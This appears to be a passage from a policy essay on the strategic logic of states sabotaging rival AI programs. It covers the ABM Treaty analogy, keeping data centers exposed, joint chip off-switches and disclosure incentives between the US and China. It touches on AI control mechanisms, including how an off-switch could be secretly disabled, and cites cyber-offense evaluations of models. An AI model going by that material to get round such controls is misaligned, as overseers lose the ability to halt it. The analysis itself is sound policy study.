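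Human hackers rarely leave such direct evidence of their motives. A suspicious government would still have reason to doubt the logs, however, because the agents or their owner could have altered them. Sending fingerprints of the logs to a neutral party as the agents work would at least make any later changes detectable. It would still be hard to prove that no official had given a secret order.

Slow investigations are another difficulty. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The two states could promise not to retaliate until they had a preliminary finding. A government would find that promise hard to keep if it thought its rival had wrecked its program to win the race during the delay.

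Penalties can make breaking a promise less attractive. Under the original decision rule, an attack that cost 10, worked half the time and averted a loss of 100 was worthwhile if the attacker's suspicion exceeded 20%. If breaking a promise cost the attacker another 10, that threshold would rise to 40%, and the government whose suspicion reached 31% after an alarm would hold back. But if it feared a loss of 1,000, the same penalty would raise the threshold only from 2% to 4%.

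Deterring covert interference takes a much larger penalty because the victim may never trace it. Under the earlier figures for covert interference, a government with a 31% suspicion expects to gain 5.2. A penalty of a little over 10 removes that gain if the victim identifies the culprit half the time, but the penalty must be 52 if the victim does so one time in ten. Better forensic work therefore strengthens the promise as much as harsher punishment does, and it lowers the risk of punishing the wrong state.

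Benefits that stop after a breach also discourage sabotage, and the victim can withdraw them without persuading anyone else to act. It could, for instance, end the attacker's access to inspections or shared safety research. These benefits matter most to a government that expects the arrangement to last. Once it believes its rival is about to gain a decisive and permanent advantage, it has little future cooperation left to lose.

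Pauly's ideal is a threat that loses its force when the target complies. A threat to withhold advanced chips comes close, because a program that stays under an agreed limit needs few new chips, while one racing for superintelligence needs as many as it can get. But the United States has already restricted chip sales to China, so it would have to relax some of those controls before it could offer continued supply as a reward for restraint.

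## Keeping AI projects deliberately open to attack

A state can more easily keep a promise of restraint if it knows it could still stop its rival later. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, therefore argues that states should leave their AI projects exposed to sabotage. It cites as a precedent the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave most of their territory undefended against each other's nuclear missiles.

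### The ABM Treaty

Missile defenses can look like preparation for a first strike. Suppose a country can shoot down 95 missiles, and its enemy has 1,000. If the enemy attacks with all of them, 905 get through and the defense has achieved almost nothing. But if the country strikes first and destroys 900, only five of the remaining 100 can get through. The enemy will fear such a strike and build more missiles.

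According to *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty* (Burr, 2001), American officials expected nationwide defenses to push both sides to add missiles and put several warheads on each, which would create pressure for more defenses. Limits on defenses would remove that pressure. They would also leave each country exposed to retaliation, so neither could gain by attacking first (Arms Control Association, *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*, 2020).

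The main limits are in the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972):

- Neither country could defend its whole territory or lay the groundwork for doing so.
- Each could have two local sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors at each.
- Neither could develop, test or deploy defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers.
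- New early-warning radars had to stand at the edge of the country and face outward.

A 1974 protocol to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty cut the number of missile defense sites each country could have from two to one. The Soviet Union kept its defense of Moscow, and the United States kept its site in North Dakota. The United States shut its site down within months of activating it in 1975 because it gave too little protection for its cost.

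The two countries checked compliance with satellites and other "national technical means". Each promised not to interfere with the other's means or deliberately conceal anything from them. According to the Arms Control Association, no earlier treaty had banned such interference.

On 13 December 2001, President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice that the United States would withdraw from the ABM Treaty. He said the treaty hindered protection against missiles from terrorists or "rogue" states (transcript in Acronym Institute, *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty, December 13*, 2001). The same day, President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia, which could already penetrate missile defenses (*Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, 2001).

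People still disagree about the effects of the withdrawal. About a year afterward, Boese found in *Missile Defense Post-ABM Treaty* that the United States was no closer to a working defense and that no country was known to have started a buildup in response. Robert Joseph, who had worked on the withdrawal in the White House, said ten years later that it had not led to disaster. In his speech, printed in *The 10th Anniversary of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Withdrawal* (Haislmaier and Holmes, 2013), he added that the largest Soviet nuclear expansion had come after the treaty was signed, and that Putin had announced large cuts on the day Bush gave notice.

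Joseph's think tank, the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2020), reports that the Soviet stockpile grew from about 15,000 weapons in 1972 to more than 40,000 in the mid-1980s. This is good evidence that the treaty did not end the arms race, but it doesn't show that the treaty had no effect. The total includes short-range weapons, which the treaty did not concern, and nobody knows how many more missiles the Soviet Union would have built against a nationwide American defense.

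Acton (2021), in *The U.S. Exit From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, calls the withdrawal an epic mistake. The American system had succeeded in only 11 of 19 tests, none of them realistic. The United States had deployed 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. The treaty would have allowed 100 in North Dakota, and Acton thinks those would have worked about as well. Russia had developed a hypersonic glider and nuclear-powered weapons to get around American defenses, and China had put several warheads on some of its missiles.

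In 2018, Putin presented the Russian weapons as an answer to the withdrawal, according to TASS's *Russia makes rapid headway in making new strategic weapons*. He had a political reason to blame Washington, and work on the glider had probably begun before the treaty ended, since Russia tested it in about 2004. But his account fits a 2001 argument in *For Russia, little loss, little gain* that both arsenals were already so large that a missile defense would not justify enlarging them. Russia looked for new ways past the defenses instead of adding thousands of warheads.

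The withdrawal probably did some harm, but slowly. Russia could wait because it already had enough missiles to overwhelm any defense the United States could build. A government that saw a rival fortify an AI project, however, might believe it had only months to act.

### The argument for staying exposed

Hendrycks and colleagues propose formal understandings that states will not fortify their AI projects. They think fortifying a giant data center is impractical anyway. Building it underground would take three to five times as long as usual and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Adding many more chips later would be very difficult, and the data center would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees. But even a rumor of fortification might convince a rival that a project was about to become unstoppable.

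The earlier decision rule shows why that matters. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that a program is dangerous. The rival would lose 100 if a dangerous program succeeded and 10 by attacking, and an attack has a 50% chance of working. Attacking now is better than never attacking, but the rival can also wait to find out whether the program is dangerous.

| The rival's choice | Expected cost |
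|---|---|
| Attack now | 10 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 25 |
| Wait, and attack only a dangerous program, with a 50% chance of success | 0.3 × (10 + 0.5 × 100) = 18 |
| Wait while hardening cuts the later chance of success to 10% | 0.3 × 100 = 30 |

If the program stays exposed, the rival is better off waiting. Waiting lets it avoid attacking harmless programs, which 70% of immediate attacks would hit. In the last row, a later attack would cost 10 and prevent an average loss of 10, so the rival would gain nothing by attacking even after learning that the program is dangerous, and it therefore attacks now. The rival switches from waiting to attacking immediately when the later chance of success falls below about 27%, so a program can add some protection without provoking an immediate attack.

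This is the best argument for deliberate vulnerability, because it applies even if the program is harmless and its owner only wants to protect it. But it depends on the rival learning the truth while sabotage can still work. If the rival has a chance *q* of learning the truth in time, its expected loss from waiting is 30 − 12*q*, which is less than 25 only if *q* is above about 42%. A state that leaves its program exposed but reveals nothing about it may therefore be attacked anyway.

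The argument also concerns programs that are still being hardened. If sabotage already had only a 10% chance of working, the rival would expect to lose 37 by attacking now, more than the 30 from doing nothing. The dangerous period is when the rival can see protection coming but can still get past it, and underground construction would make that period last for years.

Hardening early might avoid provoking an attack. At a suspicion of 5%, a rival's expected loss would be 12.5 from attacking now and 5 from doing nothing, even if the program later became impossible to stop. With these numbers, hardening provokes an attack only if suspicion is above the 20% trigger belief. A state could therefore harden its program most safely while its rivals still agreed that the program was far from the AGI threshold, provided that the hardening did not raise their suspicion.

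### Where the ABM comparison fails

Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. In the Cold War, the ability to retaliate made a first strike pointless, whereas MAIM makes the threat of a first strike permanent.

The treaty's terms support him. They left cities exposed but let both countries protect their means of retaliation. Each could put interceptors around missile silos, strengthen the silos with concrete and hide submarines at sea. An agreement modeled on MAIM would leave exposed the very thing the other side wanted to destroy.

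Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not rest on retaliation. This is a reasonable defense, but it makes the ABM Treaty a weaker precedent. Under the treaty, a country would use its enemy's vulnerability only after suffering a nuclear attack, which is hard to mistake, while under MAIM it would do so based on a judgment about what an unfinished AI program might become. The calculation above is still a reason to stay exposed, but the Cold War did not test that reasoning.

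Mueller argues in the RAND collection that the United States remained vulnerable to nuclear attack far more because missile defense was physically difficult than because Americans wanted to be vulnerable. According to Burr, Henry Kissinger told the president early in the Nixon administration that a ban on missile defenses was "probably not in our interest", because it would help the Soviets retaliate after an American first strike. The administration gave way partly because Congress was reluctant to pay for the defenses. States may likewise agree not to fortify AI projects while fortification is slow and expensive, then abandon the agreement once fortification becomes practical.

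Third parties are a larger problem for AI than they were for missile defense. Few countries could have exploited the lack of American missile defenses in 1972, but many more states and criminal groups could exploit a badly protected AI company. If ten groups each had an independent 5% chance of stealing a model each year, the chance that at least one succeeded in a given year would be about 40%. Bush left the ABM Treaty because he feared attacks from countries that had never signed it. An agreement to keep AI projects exposed would face the same objection from the start, especially after the drone attacks on data centers in 2026.

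Governments also controlled every missile interceptor, while private companies own most of the American AI industry. In a note to his chapter, Mueller says this private ownership would make it politically difficult to make the industry vulnerable enough to reassure a rival. He says it would also be physically difficult, because the industry is large and much of it is redundant. Companies keep spare capacity so that their services survive a power cut. A government would have to tell them to remove it and explain why to their customers.

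Even deciding what counts as hardening would be difficult. The ABM Treaty covered specialized equipment and defined an interceptor partly by how it had been tested, yet the United States and Russia still argued for years about which defenses against short-range missiles it allowed. They signed an agreement on this in 1997, but it never entered into force. At an AI project, a software update that keeps out criminals may also keep out a foreign intelligence service, and a backup generator protects against both storms and sabotage.

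A rival could easily misread such measures. Suppose it sees a 10% chance that a program is dangerous, and thinks that 90% of dangerous programs and 30% of harmless ones would install strong security. Seeing strong security would raise its estimate to 25%, above the trigger belief. If it instead thought that 80% of harmless programs would install strong security, its estimate would rise only to 11%. Common security standards for all large AI companies would therefore make protection less alarming, because following them would reveal little about a company's intentions.

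The treaty's ban on concealment may be a better model than its limits on defense. Governments could agree not to disguise large data centers or hide them from satellites, without promising to leave them unprotected. This would help rivals detect a breakout but give them little extra help in targeting sites they could already see. The ban would not cover software protections, which satellites cannot observe.

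### The argument for resilience

Mazarr calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. Alongside pledges not to attack, the United States would gather as much intelligence as possible on foreign AI programs and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. The plan centers on resilience. The government would help disperse, conceal and defend AI infrastructure. It would also protect power and water systems, improve cybersecurity and plan for disasters so that the rest of society could withstand attacks.

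He wants this resilience to deter attacks as secure nuclear forces did in the Cold War, when an attacker could not expect to escape retaliation and so had little reason to begin. This fits his view that superintelligence will arrive gradually, because if no single breakthrough will be decisive, a rival loses little by letting a program become harder to stop. If one could be decisive, the 30% example applies, and a rival might attack before the defenses were ready.

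Concealment also conflicts with his wish for better intelligence. If China followed the same advice and hid its AI infrastructure, the United States would know less about how close China was to the threshold. Spare capacity and faster repairs protect a program without hiding it.

Frelinger and Mueller also draw on the Cold War for their AGI Rideout strategy. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means surviving it and responding afterward, so a government does not have to act on the first warning. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, and to keep its long-term options open. They do not propose a way to win the AI race or slow it down.

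The two measures they recommend affect a rival differently. A more resilient AI industry makes American programs harder to stop, which may alarm Beijing. Countermeasures against AI-enabled weapons make the United States less afraid of a Chinese program. If China made similar preparations and cut its own feared loss from 100 to 50, then at a suspicion of 30% it would expect to lose 17.5 by attacking an American program now and only 15 by doing nothing, even if hardening made a later attack useless. It would then have no reason to attack. American hardening is therefore safest if China is also confident that it could survive an American lead.

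Mueller's chapter argues that "one cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure." He thinks many resilience measures avoid this tradeoff because they pose little threat to anyone. This holds for a rival that fears weapons, since a backup power supply cannot attack another country, but less so for a rival that fears the AI program's success, which the power supply makes more likely.

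He also warns that protecting only part of an AI industry may achieve little, since an attacker can target the remaining weak points. Partial hardening could therefore frighten a rival without protecting the program. A state might do better to spend first on measures that also serve other purposes. Mueller considers the ability to identify who carried out a covert attack unequivocally desirable, and it would also help clear a wrongly suspected rival.

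### Blocking theft without blocking disruption

Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to stop terrorists and other rogue actors from stealing their models, while leaving states able to disrupt dangerous projects. This is partly possible because a thief has to get a model out of a data center. Strict controls on outgoing data make that harder, but they do not protect the building or its power supply from a saboteur, who only has to stop the machines.

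Blocking theft would also block much covert interference, since an intruder who can copy a model may be able to corrupt it. A program closed to hackers but exposed to missiles might therefore suffer fewer mistaken attacks than one exposed to both. In the earlier figures, covert interference carried such a small loss for the attacker that it was worth trying at a suspicion of 5%. A physical strike carried a loss of 60 and worked 90% of the time. At a suspicion of 30%, the rival's expected loss would be 63 if it struck now, 30 if it did nothing, and 21 if it waited and struck only a program that proved dangerous. The rival would wait, knowing that it still had a way to stop the program.

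Hendrycks and colleagues instead recommend cyberattacks over physical strikes. This is reasonable, because a missile strike on another nuclear power could start a war. If that risk raised the cost of a strike above 90, the rival would not strike even a program it knew to be dangerous, so leaving the building exposed would not reassure anyone. But quiet, low-risk attacks are also the ones that governments are most likely to launch on weak evidence.

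The advice to build large data centers far from cities involves a similar tradeoff. Remote sites would save lives in an attack, but would also make an attack easier to justify. If the cost of a strike fell from 60 to 40, the trigger belief would drop from 67% to 44%. Mueller notes that a state might instead place likely targets near civilians to make its threat to retaliate more believable. That would endanger civilians to protect data centers, and would do the most harm if the attack was a mistake.

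### Joint off-switches

Hendrycks and colleagues also mention joint off-switches, which would let states disable AI projects together. In one possible design, a device in each advanced chip would stop it from running unless both governments regularly renewed their permission. Either government could then halt a project without damaging anything.

The rules for using the switch would matter more than the switch itself. If stopping a project required both governments' consent, a government making a bid for superintelligence would refuse. If either government could stop the other's project at almost no cost, it might do so on the slightest suspicion, or simply to get ahead. With a cost of 1 and a 90% chance of success, the trigger belief would be about 1%.

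The governments could discourage misuse of the switch by having it pause both countries' largest training runs for a fixed period, such as a month, while inspectors investigated. A government would then have to give up a month of its own progress to stop its rival, and if it used the switch by mistake, the rival would lose a month of progress rather than its data centers.

A pause could also give a rival more time to learn the truth. Suppose the rival in the 30% example has only a 30% chance of learning it before it is too late. Its expected loss is 26.4 if it waits and 25 if it attacks now, so attacking is slightly better. If a pause raises that chance to 60% but adds a loss of 1, the total expected loss from waiting falls to 23.8, and the rival no longer has a reason to attack.

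However, a switch would stop only the chips that carried it, so it would not stop a hidden project that used other chips. The owner might also find a way to disable it secretly, and the rival would learn this only when it tried to use the switch. Regular test pauses would make that harder, though each would interrupt legitimate work. A criminal or third state that took control of the switch could stop both countries' AI programs at once, so the two rivals would have to protect it better than the projects themselves.

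## Why the leader and the laggard have different reasons to disclose

A joint pause or an exchange of reports requires the same of both countries but exposes them to different risks. If the country that is ahead truthfully reports how close it is to the AGI threshold, it may confirm the fear that the report was meant to calm. If the country that is behind reports truthfully, it may reassure the leader, but it also reveals its own weakness, and the leader may decide that this is a good moment to tighten export controls or make demands.

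### Four pairings

Suppose each country needs seven months' warning to respond to a breakout by the other. The leader's breakout time is either 30 months or five months, and the laggard is either three months or 24 months behind.

| Breakout times | Who gains from truthful reports | Who might attack |
|---|---|---|
| Leader 30 months, laggard 33 | Both, because each learns it has time | Either, but only by mistake |
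| Leader 30 months, laggard 54 | Mostly the leader; the laggard also reveals its weakness | The laggard, if it expects never to catch up; the leader has little reason |
| Leader 5 months, laggard 8 | Neither, unless the small gap itself reassures | Both |
| Leader 5 months, laggard 29 | The laggard | The laggard, or a state that depends on it |

While the leader is far from the threshold, its report gives a nervous laggard a reason to wait. A laggard two years behind also learns that it is losing, but it still has 30 months to catch up, spy or negotiate.

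A leader five months from the threshold cannot offer the same reassurance. It could try to show that its lead is only three months, but that won't help if its rival expects a recursion to widen the gap. The laggard's report won't reassure the leader either. If the laggard is eight months from the threshold, the leader has one month to spare, and a leader that wants to keep a monopoly on AGI may not wait.

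If the leader is close to the threshold and the laggard is far behind, the laggard can protect itself from a mistaken attack by proving that it is 29 months away from the threshold, while the leader has strong reason to keep quiet. But the laggard may find the leader's silence as alarming as a report of its progress.

### Why silence can look like a confession

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained why sellers who can prove the quality of their goods may have to do so. Milgrom's later survey, *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008), gives the example of a salesman whose chart shows that one furnace costs less over its lifetime than another. A sensible buyer also asks what the salesman left out, because he would have shown any favorable figure he had.

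The same reasoning could apply to AI programs. Suppose a rival thinks a program's breakout time is equally likely to be 6, 12, 18, 24 or 30 months, and any state can prove its true figure without expense or risk. If no state published its figure, the rival would assume the average of 18 months. States with 24 or 30 months would look more dangerous than they were, so they would publish. The rival would then know that a silent state had at most 18 months, and would assume an average of 12. A state with 18 months would therefore publish too, which would lower the average for silent states to nine months and lead a state with 12 to publish. Only a state with six months would stay silent, and the rival could infer its figure from its silence.

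Economists call this unraveling. If it worked perfectly, nobody would need to force states to disclose, because every safe program would come forward and others could infer that the silent ones were dangerous. But it fails under conditions that are common in AI.

A state far from the threshold may still stay silent because proving its position can harm it, for instance by letting inspectors see sites that an attacker would like to find. Suppose three states are six, 12 and 18 months from the threshold, and each considers this harm as bad as looking seven months closer. If all three stay silent, a rival that can't tell them apart would estimate 12 months for each, the average. The state at 18 months would then look only six months further away by publishing proof, so it stays silent, as do the other two. A rival that assumed all three were six months away would be badly wrong about two of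 them.

Some states may also be unable to prove how far their programs are from the threshold. A government may not know about every model its companies have, or may lack the legal power to open their records. If half of all states were in this position and proof had no downside for the others, the average silent program in the example would be about 15 months from the threshold. Silence would still be evidence of danger, but much weaker evidence.

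The argument also requires both sides to agree on which facts are good news. If a country publishes a low chip count, a rival that worries about algorithms will ask why it published nothing about those. A company also has to think about more than foreign governments, because it has investors and customers who want to hear that it is strong. After Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, Chinese developers produced no new flagship model for more than two months. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) describes how this led people to ask whether Chinese models were finished. Unraveling in a market therefore pushes companies to prove how advanced they are, which is the opposite of what would reassure a government that fears AGI.

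### When doubt protects the weaker state

Information that reassures one rival may encourage another to attack. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a big power deciding whether to attack a small one that may have acquired advanced weapons. Inspectors in the model never make mistakes and cost almost nothing, yet the small power may still refuse them.

The big power's leader may be a dove, who would not attack, a hawk, who would attack in any case, or an opportunist, who attacks only if the small power is unarmed. An unarmed state therefore wants to keep the opportunist unsure whether it has weapons. An armed state may want to stay silent too. Its leader might be "crazy", which in the model means more likely to, for example, share weapons with terrorists, and inspectors can't check that. The big power might take the disclosure of weapons as a sign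 of a crazy leader and attack. Since both armed and unarmed states have reasons to stay silent, there is no unraveling.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how inspections can backfire. The small power loses 100 if it is attacked unarmed and 60 if it is attacked armed, and weapons cost 20.

| | Chance of attack | Expected loss if unarmed | Expected loss if armed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 50% if unarmed, 10% if armed | 50 | 26 |
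| No inspections | 25% either way | 25 | 35 |

The small power arms if there are inspections, whereas without them it can save the money and rely on doubt about whether it is armed. This can make both countries better off, because the big power faces fewer weapons. But the doubt lasts only if some small powers do arm, perhaps because weapons cost them less. Some opportunistic big powers also mistakenly attack a state that turns out to be armed. If weapons are so expensive that the small power wouldn't build them even with inspections, the big power gains nothing from allowing ambiguity.

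Baliga and Sjöström give Israel as a real example, since its refusal to confirm its nuclear arsenal may deter enemies without inviting sanctions or an arms race. They also cite Saddam Hussein, though historians dispute his motives. In their model, inspections are a problem because the big power cannot credibly promise to spare a state it finds unarmed. If it could make that promise, the small power would have much less reason to hide.

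The model does not transfer directly to AI because an opportunist attacks weakness, while a state following MAIM attacks a program that is becoming too strong. Doubt about whether a program is close to AGI may discourage the opportunist, but it provokes the state that fears AGI. Baliga and Sjöström also note that a state partway through a weapons program may be vulnerable in a way that a fully armed state isn't, and they leave that problem for later work. A program approaching the AGI threshold is in that position because it looks dangerous but can't yet protect anyone.

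Still, a laggard may face both kinds of enemy. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a country with one adversary that would attack if the country were weak and another that would attack if it were growing strong. Suppose each adversary attacks only if it is at least 60% sure that its condition for attacking is met, and both think the odds are even. Then neither attacks, but proof either way would reassure one and provoke the other. The country can remain ambiguous only while both adversaries have poor intelligence.

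In one version of Baliga and Sjöström's model, the big power can send a tough message, which demands inspections, or a conciliatory one. Some opportunists send the tough message because they would act on the answer. Doves and hawks both send the conciliatory one because they have already decided whether to attack and want the small power to stay unarmed. If Washington demanded to know how far China was from AGI, Beijing could reasonably conclude that an attack depended on the answer, but it could not conclude from American silence that it was safe, since a hawk would not ask either.

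### The gap between the United States and China

By most measures, China is a close laggard. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In April, CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that the model did worse in these tests than DeepSeek's own technical report suggested. The company had an incentive to look strong. A laggard with that incentive has little reason to say it is weak, so such a claim is more believable, unless the laggard has started to fear sabotage and wants to seem less threatening.

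American policymakers took comfort in estimates of a six-to-12-month lead over China until the Chinese model Kimi K3 came out, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In September, a Mozilla report put China's open-weight models, which anyone can download, only four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

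Estimates moved sharply again in the autumn. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October (Beijing time). Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. 佘 wrote that the model would cut the gap between the best open and closed models from 12 points to three. By 4 December it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), probably because American companies had since released stronger models. A week earlier, Ahmed (2026) had warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

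A leader that relaxed in June would have been alarmed in July, and one that was alarmed in October could have relaxed again by December, which is an argument against basing reassurance on the latest ranking. The unit of measurement also affects how large the gap seems. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record, which sounds much smaller than a gap of several months.

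None of these figures measures the difference in breakout times. China has far fewer advanced chips than the United States, so it could be a few months behind in released models but much further behind in an all-out effort. Beijing could support a claim that it is that much further behind by disclosing a complete chip count, but it would also be telling Washington that export controls were working.

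### What each side shows and what it keeps

Chinese and American companies disclose different things. DW reported in August that Chinese companies, cut off from the best chips, had concentrated on open models built on "good enough" technology. Foreign governments can test such models without asking Beijing. The leading American companies keep the weights of their best models private but publish a good deal about how they work, including OpenAI's perplexity scores and METR's assessment of Anthropic.

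The American disclosures show that a leader can alarm its rival by disclosing its progress. METR's report of the speed-up at Anthropic was honest and informative, and it gave Beijing a better reason to worry than it had before.

The Chinese releases have sometimes reassured the leader. Less than a week after Axios announced the end of America's lead, an outside evaluation, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found that K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking, a field that matters to armed forces. In an attack on a simulated company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In 41 tests of writing software exploits, it never achieved the most serious kind, which gives an attacker control of the target,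 while the leading models did so 20 times on average.

Such tests show less once a company removes abilities before release. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) describes how Moonshot measured its new model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it. That is good safety practice, and China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) mentioned it alongside the model's improvements. But Moonshot may still have the earlier version, so a low hacking score for the released model no longer shows that its developer lacks a model that is better at hacking.

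Unreleased models can also distort estimates of the gap. If Chinese companies published their best models immediately and American companies held theirs back for four months, a public gap of four months would be a real gap of eight. Chinese officials would underestimate how far behind they were, and a sudden American release could look to them like a breakout.

### What RAND's models imply for disclosure

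Two RAND papers model the race to AGI as a game between two countries, and they suggest when showing restraint would change a rival's behavior. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let each country choose a normal pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI receives *A* and the other *B*. If either accelerates, both suffer a cost *c*, which stands for dangers such as losing control of the AI. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance *x* of winning, which is below one half. Accelerating therefore raises a country's expected prize by

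(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*).

If *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 30%, the gain is 0.2 × 60 = 12. If *c* is 10, each country accelerates whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both accelerate even though both would be better off going slowly. Proof that the rival is going slowly would not help, because either country would accelerate anyway.

If *c* is 18, accelerating still gains a country 12, but it adds a loss of 18 only if the rival isn't already accelerating. The country therefore does better at the normal pace if it sees less than a one in three chance that its rival is accelerating. Disclosure that lowers this estimate from 50% to 20% would turn a race into mutual restraint.

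Abraham and colleagues also let the game continue over many rounds. Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, because the ordinary returns from careful development then count for more. Countries can also punish cheating in later rounds, but only if they can detect it. Both results are reasons to start an exchange while the two programs are far from AGI. However, the model assumes that the countries are equals and have the same information, which Abraham and colleagues acknowledge as limits. It is therefore of little use for analyzing a leader that has more to hide than its rival.

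*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a harsher game between the United States and China. Cooperation brings the most economic growth, but sabotage is each country's best choice whatever the other does. In that game, information about the other's restraint would not prevent an attack and could make one easier to carry out. Adding decisive new weapons or the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the incentives worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control. Evidence about those dangers may therefore encourage restraint more than evidence about who is ahead.

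### States that can neither win nor catch up

News that China is only months behind the United States may reassure Chinese leaders but frighten Russian ones, because it means that two countries are about to get too far ahead for Russia to catch up. Russia has a large nuclear arsenal but a weak AI industry. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that such a state might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' programs or stealing their best models.

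Russia also gains less from attacking either leader when there are two. Suppose Russia thinks the United States has a 20% chance of reaching AGI within a year and China, independently, has a 15% chance. Suppose also that Russia would lose 100 if either succeeded. The chance that at least one succeeds is 32%. Sabotage that worked half the time would cut the American chance to 10% and the combined chance to 23.5%, reducing Russia's expected loss by 8.5. If Russia lost 10 by attacking, the attack would not be worthwhile. If the United States were the only leader, the same attack would reduce the expected loss by 10 and break even. Russia may therefore be most dangerous to a leader with no close rival, though it may also fear American dominance much more than Chinese dominance.

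Few governments fear Russia's AI program, so disclosing it would do little to reassure them. Russia itself needs reassurance about what other countries will do. RAND's editors describe one of Mueller's approaches as "reassuring and rewarding", in which transparency or technology sharing makes peace more attractive than an attack. Of the two, sharing would matter more to Russia. But giving Russia powerful models would also help it attack, so the leaders might offer medicines and other products of AI instead.

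### Ways to share the risk of disclosure

In a simultaneous exchange, both countries would deposit sealed reports with a neutral party, which would open them on the same day. Neither could read the other's report before deciding what to admit, or back out after learning what it wanted to know. This solves the problem of who goes first, but a report that the leader is five months from the threshold would still alarm the laggard.

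Broad bands can hide who is ahead. If American breakout time is 14 months and Chinese breakout time is 21, both countries can report "more than 12 months" without China revealing how far behind it is or the United States announcing its lead. A ranking would reveal who was ahead, but not whether either country was close to danger.

The bands no longer hide which program is ahead once the leader is less than 12 months away. A certifier could instead issue one joint verdict on whether every program was more than 12 months away. With two countries, this would conceal little once the verdict turned negative, because China would know that its own program was still 19 months away and that the American one must be closer. With four, each country still more than 12 months away would have three suspects and might attack the wrong one. A joint verdict covering several countries should therefore trigger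 individual inspections as soon as it turns negative.

Benefits can compensate a laggard for revealing its weakness. Suppose the laggard values its AI program at 30, and disclosure cuts the chance of losing the program to a mistaken attack from 10% to 2%, a gain of 2.4. If it expects the leader to use the information to extract concessions worth 5, it will refuse to disclose unless it receives benefits worth at least 2.6. Advanced chips would be poor compensation, because they would shorten the breakout time that the laggard had just disclosed. Tariff relief or access to AI services run in the leader's data centers would shorten it less.

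A leader close to the threshold is harder to compensate for disclosing, because it risks an attack by doing so. Its rival could promise restraint, but would be unlikely to keep that promise if it expected to lose everything within five months. The leader would also have to offer something, such as a monitored pause that kept its breakout time from getting shorter. The two governments could agree on that pause much more easily while both still reported breakout times of "more than 12 months".
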